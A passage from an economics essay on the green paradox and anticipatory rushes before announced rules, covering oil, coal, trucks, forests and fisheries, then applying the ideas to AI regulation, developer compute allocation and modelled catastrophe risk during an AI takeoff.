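The two-period example has both. The tax moves 8.9 units from the second period to the first. If a unit does the same damage in either period, and the discount rate is also 25 per cent, the extra early damage is worth 8.9 units and the avoided later damage only 7.1. If the damage per unit grew at the discount rate, the extra and avoided damage would cancel out. Gerlagh assumes it grows more slowly.

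The strong paradox depends heavily on owners eventually selling everything. Suppose instead that the first unit costs almost nothing to extract, and each further unit costs 1 more than the one before. Without a tax, owners extract 37.5 units in the first period and 31.3 in the second. They leave the other 31.3 in the ground because extracting them would cost more than buyers would pay. When the government announces the tax of 20, owners extract 42.5 units and then 18.8. First-period extraction rises by 5, but the total falls by 7.5. This is a weak paradox without a strong one, since the tax makes the most expensive oil unprofitable, which more than offsets the early rush.

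Gerlagh obtains a similar result when the policy instead makes a clean substitute cheaper. If the stock is fixed and each unit costs the same to extract, a cheaper substitute causes both paradoxes. If extraction costs rise steadily as owners use up the stock, it causes only the weak one, because the substitute drives fossil fuels out of the market while more of them are still in the ground. If costs rise slowly at first and steeply towards the end, a slightly cheaper substitute can increase total damage while a much cheaper one reduces it.

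Both paradoxes can disappear if the substitute is already in use. The best sites for wind turbines, for example, are limited, so each additional unit of wind power costs more than the last, and an economy uses wind and oil side by side. Cheaper wind power then replaces some oil today as well as later, and in Gerlagh's model of this case, current emissions fall. Kollenbach, in *Unilateral climate policies and green paradoxes*, similarly finds no weak paradox when a single country tightens its policy while extraction costs are rising, if that country also uses a clean substitute.

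Gerlagh and Sinn differ most on whether much oil will stay in the ground. Gerlagh points out that keeping warming below 2 °C requires emissions after 2010 to stay well under 500 billion tonnes of carbon, while coal reserves alone hold between about 500 and 1,000 billion. A successful policy therefore has to leave a great deal unburned. Sinn thinks that some demand will always remain, because he can't imagine helicopters and fighter planes running on hydrogen, and that owners will eventually sell to the remaining buyers.

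In a recent model by the economist Ryan Kellogg, described in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024), the amount of oil extracted depends heavily on this remaining demand. If demand grows until 2030 and then falls to zero over 75 years, producers stop finding it worthwhile to drill new wells, and some oil stays underground. But if 15 per cent of demand survives, for aviation fuel or chemicals, they extract nearly all the oil.

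### Investors who leave early

Pumping faster requires new wells, and burning more fuel requires new power stations. The investors who pay for these also look ahead. If a coal plant needs twenty years to earn back its cost and they expect a carbon tax to make it unprofitable in ten, they will not fund it today.

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Coal phase-out* (2018) describes simulations by Nico Bauer and colleagues of how coal investors and oil owners respond to a carbon price announced in advance. In the simulations, investors began to leave coal power about ten years before the price applied, which cut emissions by 5 to 20 per cent before the policy began. Oil owners sometimes pumped more, but this effect was much smaller than the fall in coal use. This is partly because a carbon price of $20 per ton doubles the cost of using coal, while oil is much less sensitive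 to carbon pricing.

Emissions fell before the carbon price began in almost all the simulations, which used prices reaching between $25 and $300 per ton by 2050. The exception was a very low price that started very late, for example in 2050 or later. However, the simulations assume that governments can commit years ahead and that investors believe them. They also assume one carbon price for all regions, although polluting plants shifted only to a limited extent to places with weaker rules in a separate test with different prices.

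Fear of expropriation can also slow extraction by discouraging investment. Bohn and Deacon (2000), cited by Sinn, found that political risk tends to slow oil extraction because companies explore less and buy less equipment in risky countries. Frequent coups and constitutional changes, however, tended to speed it up. Sinn interprets this to mean that local clans which already own the oil hurry to sell it, while outside investors stay away.

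*Breakthrough Renewables and the Green Paradox* (van der Ploeg, 2018) includes oil exploration in its model of the paradox. Owners first decide how much to spend on finding oil, which determines how much they have to sell. The prospect of a cheap breakthrough such as fusion power makes them pump faster, but expected policy can also affect how much oil they look for.

### A paradox without scarcity

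Sinn's argument depends on when the owners of a limited stock choose to sell it. Coal is so abundant that its owners may gain little by saving it for later. *Announcing Climate Policy* (Smulders, Tsur and Zemel, 2010) shows that an announced tax can still increase coal use through the savings of ordinary households.

Suppose a country announces in 2030 that it will tax coal from 2040. Everyone expects that energy will then cost more, so that firms will produce less and households will have less to spend. Households dislike sudden drops in their standard of living, so they spend slightly less in the 2030s and save more. Firms use the savings to buy machines. The machines need energy, which still comes from untaxed coal, so by 2039 the country burns more coal than it would have if nobody had expected a tax. Coal use drops when the tax arrives, and the extra machines make up for some of the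 lost energy.

Coal use rises by a smaller percentage than the stock of machines. In the version of the model that Smulders and colleagues solve, 3 per cent more capital raises energy use by about 1 per cent if capital receives a third of income after energy costs.

The tax also gives households a reason to save less, because machines will earn lower returns once energy is expensive. Which motive is stronger depends on how willing households are to let their spending vary between years. Economists measure this willingness with the *intertemporal elasticity of substitution*, which is low if people strongly prefer steady spending. The paradox arises if this elasticity multiplied by capital's share of income is below 1. With a capital share of a third and an elasticity of 0.5, the product is about 0.17. Smulders and colleagues conclude that the condition holds for any realistic values.

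They find the same effect if households don't know when the tax will start and see a constant chance of it starting at any time. Because households can't plan for the exact date, their spending falls suddenly when the tax arrives. They still save more beforehand to soften the fall, and the country still uses more coal before the tax starts.

The result depends on what people build with their savings. Smulders and colleagues include solar power, but they assume that the economy runs entirely on fossil fuels until the tax begins. They also assume that machines remain useful afterwards, whatever energy drives them. In the simulations by Bauer and colleagues, investors can build low-carbon plants early, and a new coal plant loses much of its value once the carbon price applies. An announced tax therefore encourages investment in machines that can run on any energy, such as sewing machines, but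 discourages investment in coal plants. Emissions before the tax depend on which effect is larger.

### Evidence from coal and oil markets

Economists have trouble testing the paradox because owners respond to what they expect, and a market may react to a law long before legislators pass it. The US Acid Rain Program at least gave the market time to react, since Congress adopted it in 1990 and its limits on sulphur dioxide from power stations first applied in 1995. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014) compared coal markets before and after its adoption and, as Norman and Schlenker note, found that high-sulphur coal became cheaper. This fits the idea that mine owners tried to sell it while they could. But pollution rises early only if power stations also burn more of that coal, and the study found no evidence that they did.

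*Green Expectations* (Lemoine, 2017) studies the failure of a US bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions. Congress debated the cap, known in the House of Representatives as the Waxman-Markey bill, in 2009 and 2010, but the effort broke down in the Senate in April 2010. If the prospect of a cap had led producers to sell coal early, the bill's failure should have raised coal prices. Prices did rise, by $1.30 per short ton according to the paper's earlier version (Lemoine, 2013).

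The price seems to have risen because holders stored more coal once they no longer expected a carbon price. Lemoine estimates that the debate may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by April 2010, less than the United States then emitted in a day. The evidence therefore supports a weak paradox, though a small one. The 2013 version also concludes that the bill would eventually have reduced cumulative emissions if it had passed.

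Norman and Schlenker doubt that Lemoine's event gives a clean test. Senator Lindsey Graham abandoned the bill on Monday 26 April, but its chance of passing on a betting market had already fallen by about ten percentage points over the weekend, and it rose by almost five points on the Monday. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill was also unfolding that week, which makes it hard to tell what moved fuel prices.

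Norman and Schlenker's study uses many small changes in expectations instead of one large one. On the betting site Intrade, people could buy a contract that paid a dollar if the United States had a cap-and-trade system by the end of 2010, so a price of 30 cents implied a chance of about 30 per cent. The price ranged from 0 to 57 cents between May 2009 and December 2010, peaking when the House passed the bill. They compared its daily changes with changes in the price of oil for delivery 1 to 24 months ahead, allowing for movements in the stock market.

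When the law became more likely, oil prices fell. Prices for later deliveries fell more, whereas a temporary disturbance usually affects them less. Traders also stored less oil, although low prices normally encourage them to store more, because future prices had fallen further than current ones and made storage less profitable. Prices fell even for delivery within months, whereas contracts for 2012 could have fallen only because the House bill's cap would begin that year.

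Cheap oil might instead have made the bill easier to pass, which would produce the same pattern. Norman and Schlenker found a stronger effect on days when the betting price moved sharply, often because of committee meetings that Congress had scheduled well in advance. They also found no sign that the betting price responded to the previous day's oil price, as it might have if oil were driving politics.

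They estimate that passing the bill would have raised current world oil consumption by 2 per cent (an earlier version of the study gave a range of 2 to 4 per cent), and that the debate alone raised it by a total of 8 million metric tons, about a day's worth. Since the bill never passed, the 2 per cent figure is extrapolated from market movements and from a chance of passage that never went above 57 per cent.

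In the studies of coal and oil, traders stored less fuel when they expected stricter policy, but the findings on investment are less consistent. According to Norman and Schlenker, Merrill (2018) found that oil and gas companies brought forward investment in wells after climate bills left committee in Congress. Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023), in *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment*, used text to measure companies' exposure to climate policy and found that such policies reduced investment by publicly traded oil and gas companies by 6.5 per cent worldwide between 2015 and 2019. European companies cut investment the most.

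The difference may come partly from how soon the investments pay off. A company that fears a tax in ten years can gain by drilling a well that will produce next year, and also by cancelling a project that would start producing after the tax begins. The two studies also cover different companies. Bogmans and colleagues' sample leaves out state-owned producers whose shares are not publicly traded, including some of the large oil owners that most worried Sinn.

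## Measured rushes before rules on trucks, land and fishing

In the green paradox, oil owners extract their oil faster because their stock is limited and a coming policy will make it worth less. Trucks, pines and tuna can be replaced, but researchers have still found people in all three industries rushing to act before a rule. Others dispute the findings on trucks and tuna.

### Trucks bought before a cleaner engine

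In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalised new emission limits for heavy diesel trucks, starting with model year 2007. The limits cut permitted fine particles by 90 per cent and nitrogen oxides by about 92 per cent. They applied only to new engines, so the owner of a truck built to the old standard could keep using it for the rest of its life.

The EPA expected the new equipment to add $3,230 to the price of a truck at first and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Manufacturers and industry analysts expected surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000, on trucks that could cost well over $100,000. If a haulage firm borrows $100,000 at 6 per cent, buying a truck one month early costs about $500 in interest. The money saved by avoiding a $10,000 surcharge would cover up to 20 months of interest, although the truck would also start to wear out before the firm needed it. Some analysts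 openly advised firms to buy early.

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), in *Anticipation and environmental regulation*, estimate that firms bought 31,164 extra trucks ahead of the standard, and that sales then fell by a similar amount. Their 2017 working paper uses monthly US sales of the heaviest class of truck from 1991 to 2015, and adjusts for economic growth, oil prices, the year and the season. In the seven months before the standard took effect, firms bought 4,452 more trucks a month than these factors would predict, or about 31 per cent of average monthly sales. In the next seven months they bought 5,226 fewer a month. The difference between the rise and the fall could easily be due to chance, so the rush seems to have moved purchases earlier without changing their total.

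The study has no comparison group because Canada adopted the same standards at the same time and Mexico followed a model year later. The researchers therefore had to separate the rush from the effects of oil prices, which rose 66 per cent in 2007. Their estimate of the monthly increase is 2,248 trucks if they count five months as the rush and 7,376 if they count six. They also treat July 2007 as the month the standard took effect, and an earlier start would change which months belong to the rush.

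The consultancy ERM (2022) compared heavy vehicles with cars and light trucks around four engine standards between 2004 and 2014. It found some significant effects on production and sales, but its models generally did not support a rush followed by a slump. It found no effect on manufacturing jobs. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had considered and rejected a similar comparison because oil prices and economic growth probably affect sales of heavy trucks and smaller vehicles differently. If they are right, ERM's comparison could hide a real rush or suggest one that never happened.

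The evidence from other truck standards is mixed. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins saw no similarly strong spikes around the standards of 1998, 2002 and 2010. Lam and Bausell (2007) did find a spike before the 2002 standards, which the EPA had brought forward from 2004. They estimate that US and Canadian truck production rose by 20 to 23 per cent in the six months before the deadline, but they did not test whether it fell afterwards.

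Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest that 2007 stands out because that year's standard was the most expensive of the four and often required technology that haulage firms had never used. A firm that bought early got a lower price and an engine it already trusted.

In the researchers' model, the extra trucks bought in the rush also push freight rates down, so the oldest and dirtiest trucks no longer earn enough to cover their costs and owners scrap them early. This offsets some of the new trucks' pollution, and in theory total emissions could rise or fall. The 2018 study estimates the environmental damage at up to $118 million over the lifetimes of the extra trucks, or about $3,800 per truck. The EPA expected the standard's yearly cuts in pollution to prevent about 8,300 deaths, so the rush probably reduced the standard's benefit only slightly.

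### Timber cut before a woodpecker arrived

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 bars landowners from harming an endangered animal, including by damaging its habitat. The red-cockaded woodpecker, a protected species, nests in old pines in the American South. Federal guidelines from 1985 required a private owner to protect 60 to 300 acres of forest for each colony. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) cites estimates that setting aside 200 acres for one colony cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber sales.

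For an individual owner, this rule has no fixed application date. The restrictions begin when woodpeckers move in, and until then the owner can legally cut every tree. In Lueck and Michael's model, an owner cuts early if

chance that birds arrive × chance that the government finds them × value lost to restrictions > cost of cutting early

This resembles the earlier condition for an AI developer, with the chance that birds arrive replacing the chance that a rule starts on time. If an owner has $100,000 at stake and a 10 per cent chance of restrictions, cutting early is worthwhile if it costs less than $10,000, and it often costs much less. For an owner who cares only about timber, the best age to cut southern pine is about 30 to 35 years. Owners who keep older trees often do so for hunting or scenery, and they may even earn more from timber by cutting sooner.

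Lueck and Michael tested the model on 1,199 privately owned forest plots in North Carolina, which the US Forest Service surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Owners cut 385 of them between the surveys. The researchers compared plots that had many woodpecker colonies nearby with plots that had few or none, allowing for the age, species and value of the trees. A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1 per cent chance of being cut if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9 per cent chance if there were 171.

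Owners in areas with many colonies also cut their trees about three years younger on average. Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably made large changes while most made none. If a tenth of owners cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years. One North Carolina landowner, Ben Cone, shortened his cutting cycle from 80 years to 40 to protect himself from a growing woodpecker population.

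Most plots with many colonies nearby were in one region of the state, the Sandhills, so they might have differed from other plots in ways the survey didn't record. The researchers also found no statistically significant effect when they counted only colonies within five miles. They suggest that some owners that close to a colony may already have had woodpeckers and been unable to cut. A separate study, Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, supports the main result. It found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut timber and to clear the whole stand.

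A 1996 guide for developers also provides direct evidence of motive. In it, the National Association of Home Builders explained that the surest way to avoid problems with the Act was to keep land unfit for protected species, which it called the "scorched earth" technique.

Lueck and Michael estimate that owners in the southern Coastal Plain cut 5,090 to 15,144 acres of pine to avoid the rules, or roughly 0.5 to 1.6 per cent of the region's suitable forest. Under ideal conditions, this land could have supported 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies. The birds can feed in pines about 30 years old but usually nest in trees over 70, so the habitat will take decades to grow back.

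The early cutting seems to have faded as the rules became less strict. In 1992 the government drafted new guidelines that roughly halved the amount of old forest an owner had to protect. In 1995 it introduced "Safe Harbor" agreements, under which owners protect the birds already on their land and face no further restrictions if more arrive. In a follow-up paper, Lueck and Michael (2004) again found early cutting in the 1980s but little evidence of it in the 1990s. Their model predicts this when restrictions cost owners less, but the finding doesn't prove that the new policies caused the change.

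Fear of the rules can still cause local rushes. *More on ESA-Induced Habitat Loss*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, issued 368 timber-cutting permits in less than a year, largely because landowners were worried about restrictions to protect woodpeckers.

Proposed land-use rules can have a similar effect. In *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (2006), List, Margolis and Osgood found that landowners near Tucson, Arizona, developed land inside a proposed protected habitat for a pygmy owl sooner than comparable land outside it. In early 1999, after North Carolina regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners rushed to dig ditches. Lueck and Michael cite a newspaper report that within a few months landowners had developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland as the state normally lost in a year.

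### Tuna boats and ocean closures

The Phoenix Islands Protected Area is a stretch of the Pacific about the size of California, belonging to the island nation of Kiribati. At first, Kiribati banned fishing in only a small part of it. In June 2014, Kiribati's president announced that all commercial fishing in the area would end on 1 January 2015, as Howard (2014) reported in *Pacific Nation Bans Fishing in One of World's Largest Marine Parks*. People had been searching online for news of a possible closure since September 2013, so boat owners had between six and sixteen months' notice.

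*The blue paradox* (McDermott, Meng and colleagues, 2019) used satellite tracking to estimate how many hours boats spent fishing each day. It compared the protected area with the waters around Kiribati's two other island chains, 500 to 1,000 kilometres away, where boats catch mostly the same kinds of tuna. Fishing in the two regions followed almost the same trend from January 2012 to August 2013, then increased in the protected area but not in the comparison waters. The paper estimates that fishing before the closure was 130 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been.

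Once the ban began, fishing in the area fell to almost nothing. McDermott and colleagues calculate that the closure took a year and a half to prevent as much fishing as the rush had added. Fish stocks might need longer to recover if the rush damaged habitat or left too few adults to breed.

The closure lasted eight years. According to Undercurrent News' *Kiribati reopens vast area to tuna fishing* (2023), the government decided to reopen the area from January 2023 after a study found that the closure had done a negligible amount to conserve skipjack and bigeye tuna. If the closure helped these species so little, the sixteen months of extra fishing probably did them little lasting harm.

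It is puzzling that the boats hurried at all. Where anyone can fish, boats should keep coming until another trip earns no profit, and news of a future closure does not make that trip more profitable. A forest owner, by contrast, loses something valuable if the government restricts how the forest is used.

McDermott and colleagues suggest that fishing fleets had something like ownership, because Kiribati limits access by selling fishing days to some types of boat and experienced crews know the best places to fish. They found that each fleet increased its fishing roughly in proportion to its earlier share, which supports this idea. South Korean boats fished the most both before and during the rush. Alternatively, the tuna stock may still have been shrinking, in which case profits might not yet have reached zero.

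Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues (2018), in *Unraveling the blue paradox*, reject this explanation entirely. They argue that a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, caused the surge, and point out that fishing also increased in other countries' waters and on the high seas, where no closure was coming.

El Niño may have improved fishing more around the Phoenix Islands than elsewhere in Kiribati's waters, in which case McDermott and colleagues' comparison would not rule it out. However, controlling for sea surface temperature did not change the pattern, and the gap between the two regions became significant in late 2013, slightly before the 2014–2016 surge that Hanich and colleagues describe. These findings support the view that fishing increased in response to the closure, but El Niño could still account for part of the 130 per cent increase.

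Favourable fishing conditions can look like a rush to fish before a closure. On 15 September 2016 President Obama created a marine reserve in the Atlantic southeast of Massachusetts, and most commercial fishing there had to stop two months later. Lynham (2022), in *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening*, found that several tuna boats appeared in the reserve during those two months, although none had fished there in the same weeks of 2014 or 2015. But activity just outside the boundary had also risen, and the boats showed no special preference for the area about to close.

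Boats had little reason to rush into this reserve. The fleets that Lynham studied had done less than 1 per cent of their fishing inside it, and the two months fell outside the main local season for squid and mackerel. When President Trump reopened the reserve in 2020, boats did not fish there more than they had before the closure.

McDermott and colleagues also estimate that if governments announced reserves covering 30 per cent of every major fishing region, and crews everywhere responded as they had in the Phoenix Islands, the share of the world's fisheries with too much fishing would temporarily rise from 65 to 72 per cent. Lynham's result suggests that this estimate is too simple, because some of the new reserves would contain few fish worth rushing to catch.

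### Old plants that stay in use

An exemption for existing equipment can keep it in use for years after the rush ends. Such exemptions are common in the United States, where many environmental standards depend on when a plant or vehicle first entered use, according to *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005). From 1977, a federal programme called New Source Review required expensive sulphur dioxide controls on new coal boilers but not on existing ones.

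This makes an old boiler more valuable to its owner. A replacement now costs more, so the owner has reason to repair the old boiler and retire it later. The old boiler may also be cheaper to run than one with sulphur controls, so the owner may use it for more hours each year. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) studies these effects in US coal power and warns that such exemptions can significantly distort how the industry develops. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins cite Maloney and Brady (1988) on power plants and Gruenspecht (1982) on cars as evidence that stricter rules for new equipment delay the replacement of old equipment.

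Suppose an old plant emits 10 units of sulphur dioxide a year. Without the rule, its owner would replace it in five years with a plant that emits 6 units a year. The rule requires a replacement that emits only 1 unit a year, but this costs so much that the owner runs the old plant for ten extra years, which adds 40 units of emissions. The cleaner plant then saves 5 units a year, so it takes another eight years to offset the increase.

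An owner can respond this way without advance notice. If the government imposed the rule overnight, nobody could rush to build a plant beforehand, but owners of existing plants would still have reason to keep them.

The rush to buy trucks and the exemption have opposite effects on how long old trucks stay in use. The trucks bought early push freight rates down, so owners scrap their oldest trucks. Once new trucks cost more, firms buy fewer of them, freight rates rise and owners keep their remaining trucks longer.

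### What makes a rush large

The cases differ in how much notice people had, what it cost them to act early and what they gained.

| Case | Notice | Cost of acting early | Gain from acting early | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks, 2007 | About six years | Interest and wear | A truck exempt for life | Large rush, but disputed |
| Woodpecker habitat, 1984–90 | No fixed date | Often small | Decades without suitable habitat | Moderate rise in cutting |
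| Phoenix Islands, 2013–14 | 6 to 16 months | Fuel and crew time | The extra catch | Large rush, but disputed |
| Atlantic reserve, 2016 | Two months | Fuel and crew time | Very little extra catch | No rush found |

Most clearly, people hurry more when a rule would cost them more. The truck standards all exempted existing vehicles, but Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found a strong rush only before the most expensive one. They also predicted that buyers would not rush to avoid later fuel-efficiency standards, because those standards would save truck owners more on fuel than they added to the purchase price. North Carolina landowners seem to have stopped rushing to cut timber when the government reduced the cost of having woodpeckers on their land.

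Long notice seems to matter less. Haulage firms knew about the 2007 standard about six years before it took effect, but the measured rush lasted only seven months. In the researchers' model, a firm that buys trucks too early gets fewer years of high freight rates after the rule starts, so it does better to wait until just before the date. North Carolina's landowners needed only a few months to drain a lot of wetland. Long notice should make more difference when the work is slow, as with building a power plant or training a large AI model.

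Much of the harm depends on how long the exemption lasts, as in the earlier example of an AI model launched just before a rule. Fishing boats got no exemption from the Phoenix Islands closure, so their advantage ended with the last catch before it. A truck bought early kept its old engine and polluted more, for as long as it ran, than a truck built under the new rule would have.

*Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael, 1998), an early study of the woodpecker rules, found that industrial landowners responded to the risk of restrictions while other private owners did not. The ease of acting early probably explains part of this difference. A timber company can send out a crew sooner, but a family that keeps old pines for their beauty loses something it values by cutting them early.

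Large rushes are probably less common than these cases suggest. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins chose the 2007 standard because it was the most important truck rule in their 25 years of data, and the trade press had already predicted a rush. Lueck and Michael chose a species whose habitat is valuable as timber and easy to destroy. Researchers have less reason to look for a rush when a rule is cheap to follow or covers an activity that people can't easily do sooner.

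## How AI differs from an exhaustible resource

The green paradox depends on scarcity, because an oil owner who sells a barrel this year has one fewer to sell next year. Training an AI model this year doesn't stop a developer from training another next year, and probably a better one. A developer therefore has reason to hurry only if, for some other reason, what it does before a rule takes effect changes what happens afterward.

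### Output without a fixed stock

Suppose many firms can make a product for 40 a unit, in any quantity, and the price in each period is 100 − q when they sell q units in total. They produce until the price falls to 40, so they sell 60 units in each of two periods. The government then announces a tax of 20 per unit for the second period. Sales in that period fall to 40 units, because the price must rise to 60 to cover cost and tax. First-period sales stay at 60 units, because a sixty-first unit would sell for 39 and lose money whatever happens later.

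The outcome changes if the firms share a fixed stock of 100 units. They would like to sell 120 over the two periods, so they have to ration. At the 25 per cent interest rate from the earlier oil example, they sell 51.1 units in the first period and 48.9 in the second. Once the government announces the tax, they sell 60 and then 40. First-period sales rise by 8.9 units, to the level they would reach without a fixed stock. The increase consists entirely of sales the firms had held back because their stock was limited, which firms without a fixed stock have no reason to do.

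An exemption can produce a much larger rush. Suppose there is no fixed stock, the product can be stored, and the tax applies only to units made in the second period. A unit made in the first period costs 40, which interest raises to 50 by the second period. A unit made in the second period costs 60 with tax. Firms therefore make the whole second-period supply in the first period.

| Case | Output before the tax is known | Output after the announcement |
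|---|---|---|
| No fixed stock | 60, then 60 | 60, then 40 |
| Fixed stock of 100 | 51.1, then 48.9 | 60, then 40 |
| No fixed stock, storable product, early units exempt | 60, then 60 | 110, then 0 |

Early output rises by 50 units, more than five times the rise with a fixed stock. It doesn't rise if the tax is below 10, because storing a unit then costs more than paying the tax, or if more than a sixth of the stored units spoil. Trucks are similar to these storable units, since a haulage firm could buy one early and keep it exempt for life.

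### What connects the periods in AI

For AI, the closest equivalent to a stored unit is a model that stays in use after the application date under an exemption. It may lose value quickly as customers move to newer models. However, a developer can serve all its customers with copies of one exempt model if it has the chips to run them, whereas a haulage firm that wants fifty exempt trucks has to buy fifty.

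A rule can have this effect without containing an exemption. If a law restricts new training runs but doesn't cover finished models, every model trained before it takes effect remains available afterwards. A developer then has reason to finish its run early, even if it doesn't plan to release the model soon.

Chips also last, so a firm that expects trouble buying them next year can stockpile them now. This makes hardware the part of AI most like a storable commodity.

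What a developer learns before a rule takes effect can also help it afterward, even if the rule gives older models no relief. Suppose every model on sale must pass outside tests starting in January. A developer that finishes a model in November can use it to write code and run experiments for the next one, and what its staff learn in those weeks will still be useful after the tests begin.

Competition also links the periods before and after a regulatory date, because a lead that a developer gains before the date may last beyond it. In oil markets, an owner who sells early lowers the current price, which gives other owners more reason to wait. AI may lack this restraint, because when one developer moves ahead, others can learn from its work and speed up.

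In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models this with a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining capability gap each month by learning from the leader, and this learning accounts for 81 per cent of its progress at the start. At this rate, if the leader makes a sudden extra advance and keeps it, the follower gains about a third of that advance within four months. Gan chose the rate to match the AI Futures Project's judgments about how far behind the follower is and how long it would need to catch up. Nobody has measured the rate, and companies in one country may copy each other faster or slower.

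### Early and late starts

A developer can't save computing time for later the way an oil owner can leave oil in the ground. If its chips sit idle in January, it can't use those hours in March. That gives it some reason to hurry, but waiting sets it back less than the lost hours suggest because it will have more chips later.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan follows one lab through the takeoff period, which in this paper starts when AI fully automates software engineering. The lab's compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. At full speed the lab spends half its compute on making models more capable and finishes in 18 months. If it starts a year late, it can do the same research at the same pace with a quarter of its former share, or one eighth of its compute. Every milestone arrives exactly a year late, and the other seven eighths of the compute are free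 for other uses. (If the lab went back to using half its compute, it would finish only about five months late.)

By the same arithmetic, the lab would need 79 per cent of its compute for capability research to follow the path four months ahead of schedule. To follow it six months ahead, the lab would need all its compute, leaving none for customers or safety. A developer can bring forward a single launch by cutting tests, but it would have to buy or rent more chips to bring forward a whole research programme by much.

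A shortage of idle chips also limits how much extra research developers can do just before a deadline. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand for it has historically exceeded capacity. When demand exceeds capacity, extra research must take chips from customers or from safety work.

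In the scenario of *Risk Ceilings*, 45 per cent of compute serves customers and 5 per cent goes to safety research. The speed of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it uses, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. If the lab moved all of its customers' compute into capability research for the first four months, it would be about 1.3 months ahead at the end of that period by the model's formula, but would have earned nothing from customers during it. If it moved only the safety compute, it would gain about five days. Safety learning would run at half its usual rate during those months, which would make every later hazard about 19 per cent higher. On these numbers, cutting safety research is a poor way to meet a deadline, even for a developer that cares only moderately about safety.

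Waiting sets a lab back little technically, but it can still hurt its business. In one of Gan's policies, the lab spends a year only on safety research, then follows its original path and puts all spare compute into safety. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services. Gan also assumes that compute keeps growing whatever the lab does. If a company pays for chips out of sales, or has to impress investors with new products, its compute might not quadruple during a year without new products.

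### What an early model does to later ones

In the two-period oil example, owners who extracted 8.9 more units in the first period extracted 8.9 fewer in the second. Developing an AI model early, by contrast, tends to make later models arrive sooner. Gan assumes that, with the same compute, a model at the end of the takeoff period does research ten times as fast as one at the start. Any progress a lab makes during a push therefore helps it reach the next level sooner.

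The lead does shrink when measured in months. The lab's research capacity doubles every year, so work that takes six weeks now will take three weeks a year from now. The lab was 1.3 months ahead after its four-month push and would be about 20 days ahead a year later. Later models still arrive earlier than they would have without the push, but by a smaller margin.

Publishing a model's weights is as irreversible as burning oil, but rushing to publish can do more than change the timing. If oil owners were going to sell their whole stock anyway, selling faster only means the oil is burned sooner. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights in December to escape a rule that starts in January. If it had planned to publish them in March and the rule would have allowed it, the weights are available three months earlier. If the rule would have stopped publication, the rush has created a danger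 that would otherwise never have existed, and strangers can go on using the model indefinitely.

### Safety knowledge and the cost of being early

Even a model that passes the same tests may be more dangerous if it arrives sooner, because people will know less about how to make it safe. Gan's *Risk Ceilings* model represents this with a stock of safety knowledge, S, and the formula

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

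State hazard is already a monthly figure, but step hazard comes with each gain in capability, so the formula multiplies step hazard by the speed of progress to get a monthly figure. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards by the same proportion. It includes methods for giving models the goals their developers intend, seeing what happens inside them and testing them.

At the usual level of safety research, S grows by 0.086 a month, and each month's work reduces every later hazard by 8.3 per cent. If the lab takes a step four months early, the stock of knowledge is smaller, so the step's hazard is e^(4 × 0.086), or about 1.41, times as large. A step that would have carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on its original date now carries a chance of about 1.4 per cent.

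The effect is larger if the whole path moves. At full speed, the scenario has a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under the formula, this rises to about 86 per cent if takeoff starts four months earlier, with safety knowledge four months behind. It falls to about 63 per cent if takeoff starts four months later and safety research continues at its usual level.

These results depend on the learning rate of 0.086, which Gan did not measure. The AI Futures Project judged that a strict system of outside risk assessment would cut the 75 per cent risk to about 40 per cent. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start and solves for the learning rate that would produce the same fall. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, a step taken four months early is only 1.19 times as dangerous. If it achieves nothing, taking a step early is no more dangerous, and going slowly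 adds danger because each risky state lasts longer. Limits on compute that stretched the takeoff from 18 to 30 months would then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

Safety researchers may also need advanced models to study. Gan tests this by assuming that their productivity triples as models improve, and that half of what they learned from the earliest models is useless by the end. The best time for a year-long pause then moves from the start to the tenth month. Pausing then leaves a 27 per cent probability of catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent for pausing at once. If researchers learn mainly from the newest models, an early launch also lets them learn some of this sooner, so the figure of 1.41 overstates the harm.

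The value of a month's pause depends on when in the takeoff it happens. At the start, the current model is fairly safe and most of the danger lies ahead, so a one-month pause with ordinary safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 per cent. By month 16, the current model is so dangerous that pausing adds more risk than the research removes. A rule that makes labs hurry through the early stages could therefore do more harm than the low risk of those stages suggests.

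More chips are a poor substitute for lost time in this model. Raising safety research's share of compute from 5 to 100 per cent multiplies the rate of safety learning by only 2.74. Gan considers a regulator that wants to keep the hazard below about 5 per cent a month without delaying any milestone by more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard is 57 times that limit, so the lab must halve it nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with every chip on safety research, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months and can't meet both goals if safety research proceeds at less than 57 per cent of the fitted rate. If a rush used up four of those months, that minimum would rise to about 66 per cent.

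### When faster progress lowers total risk

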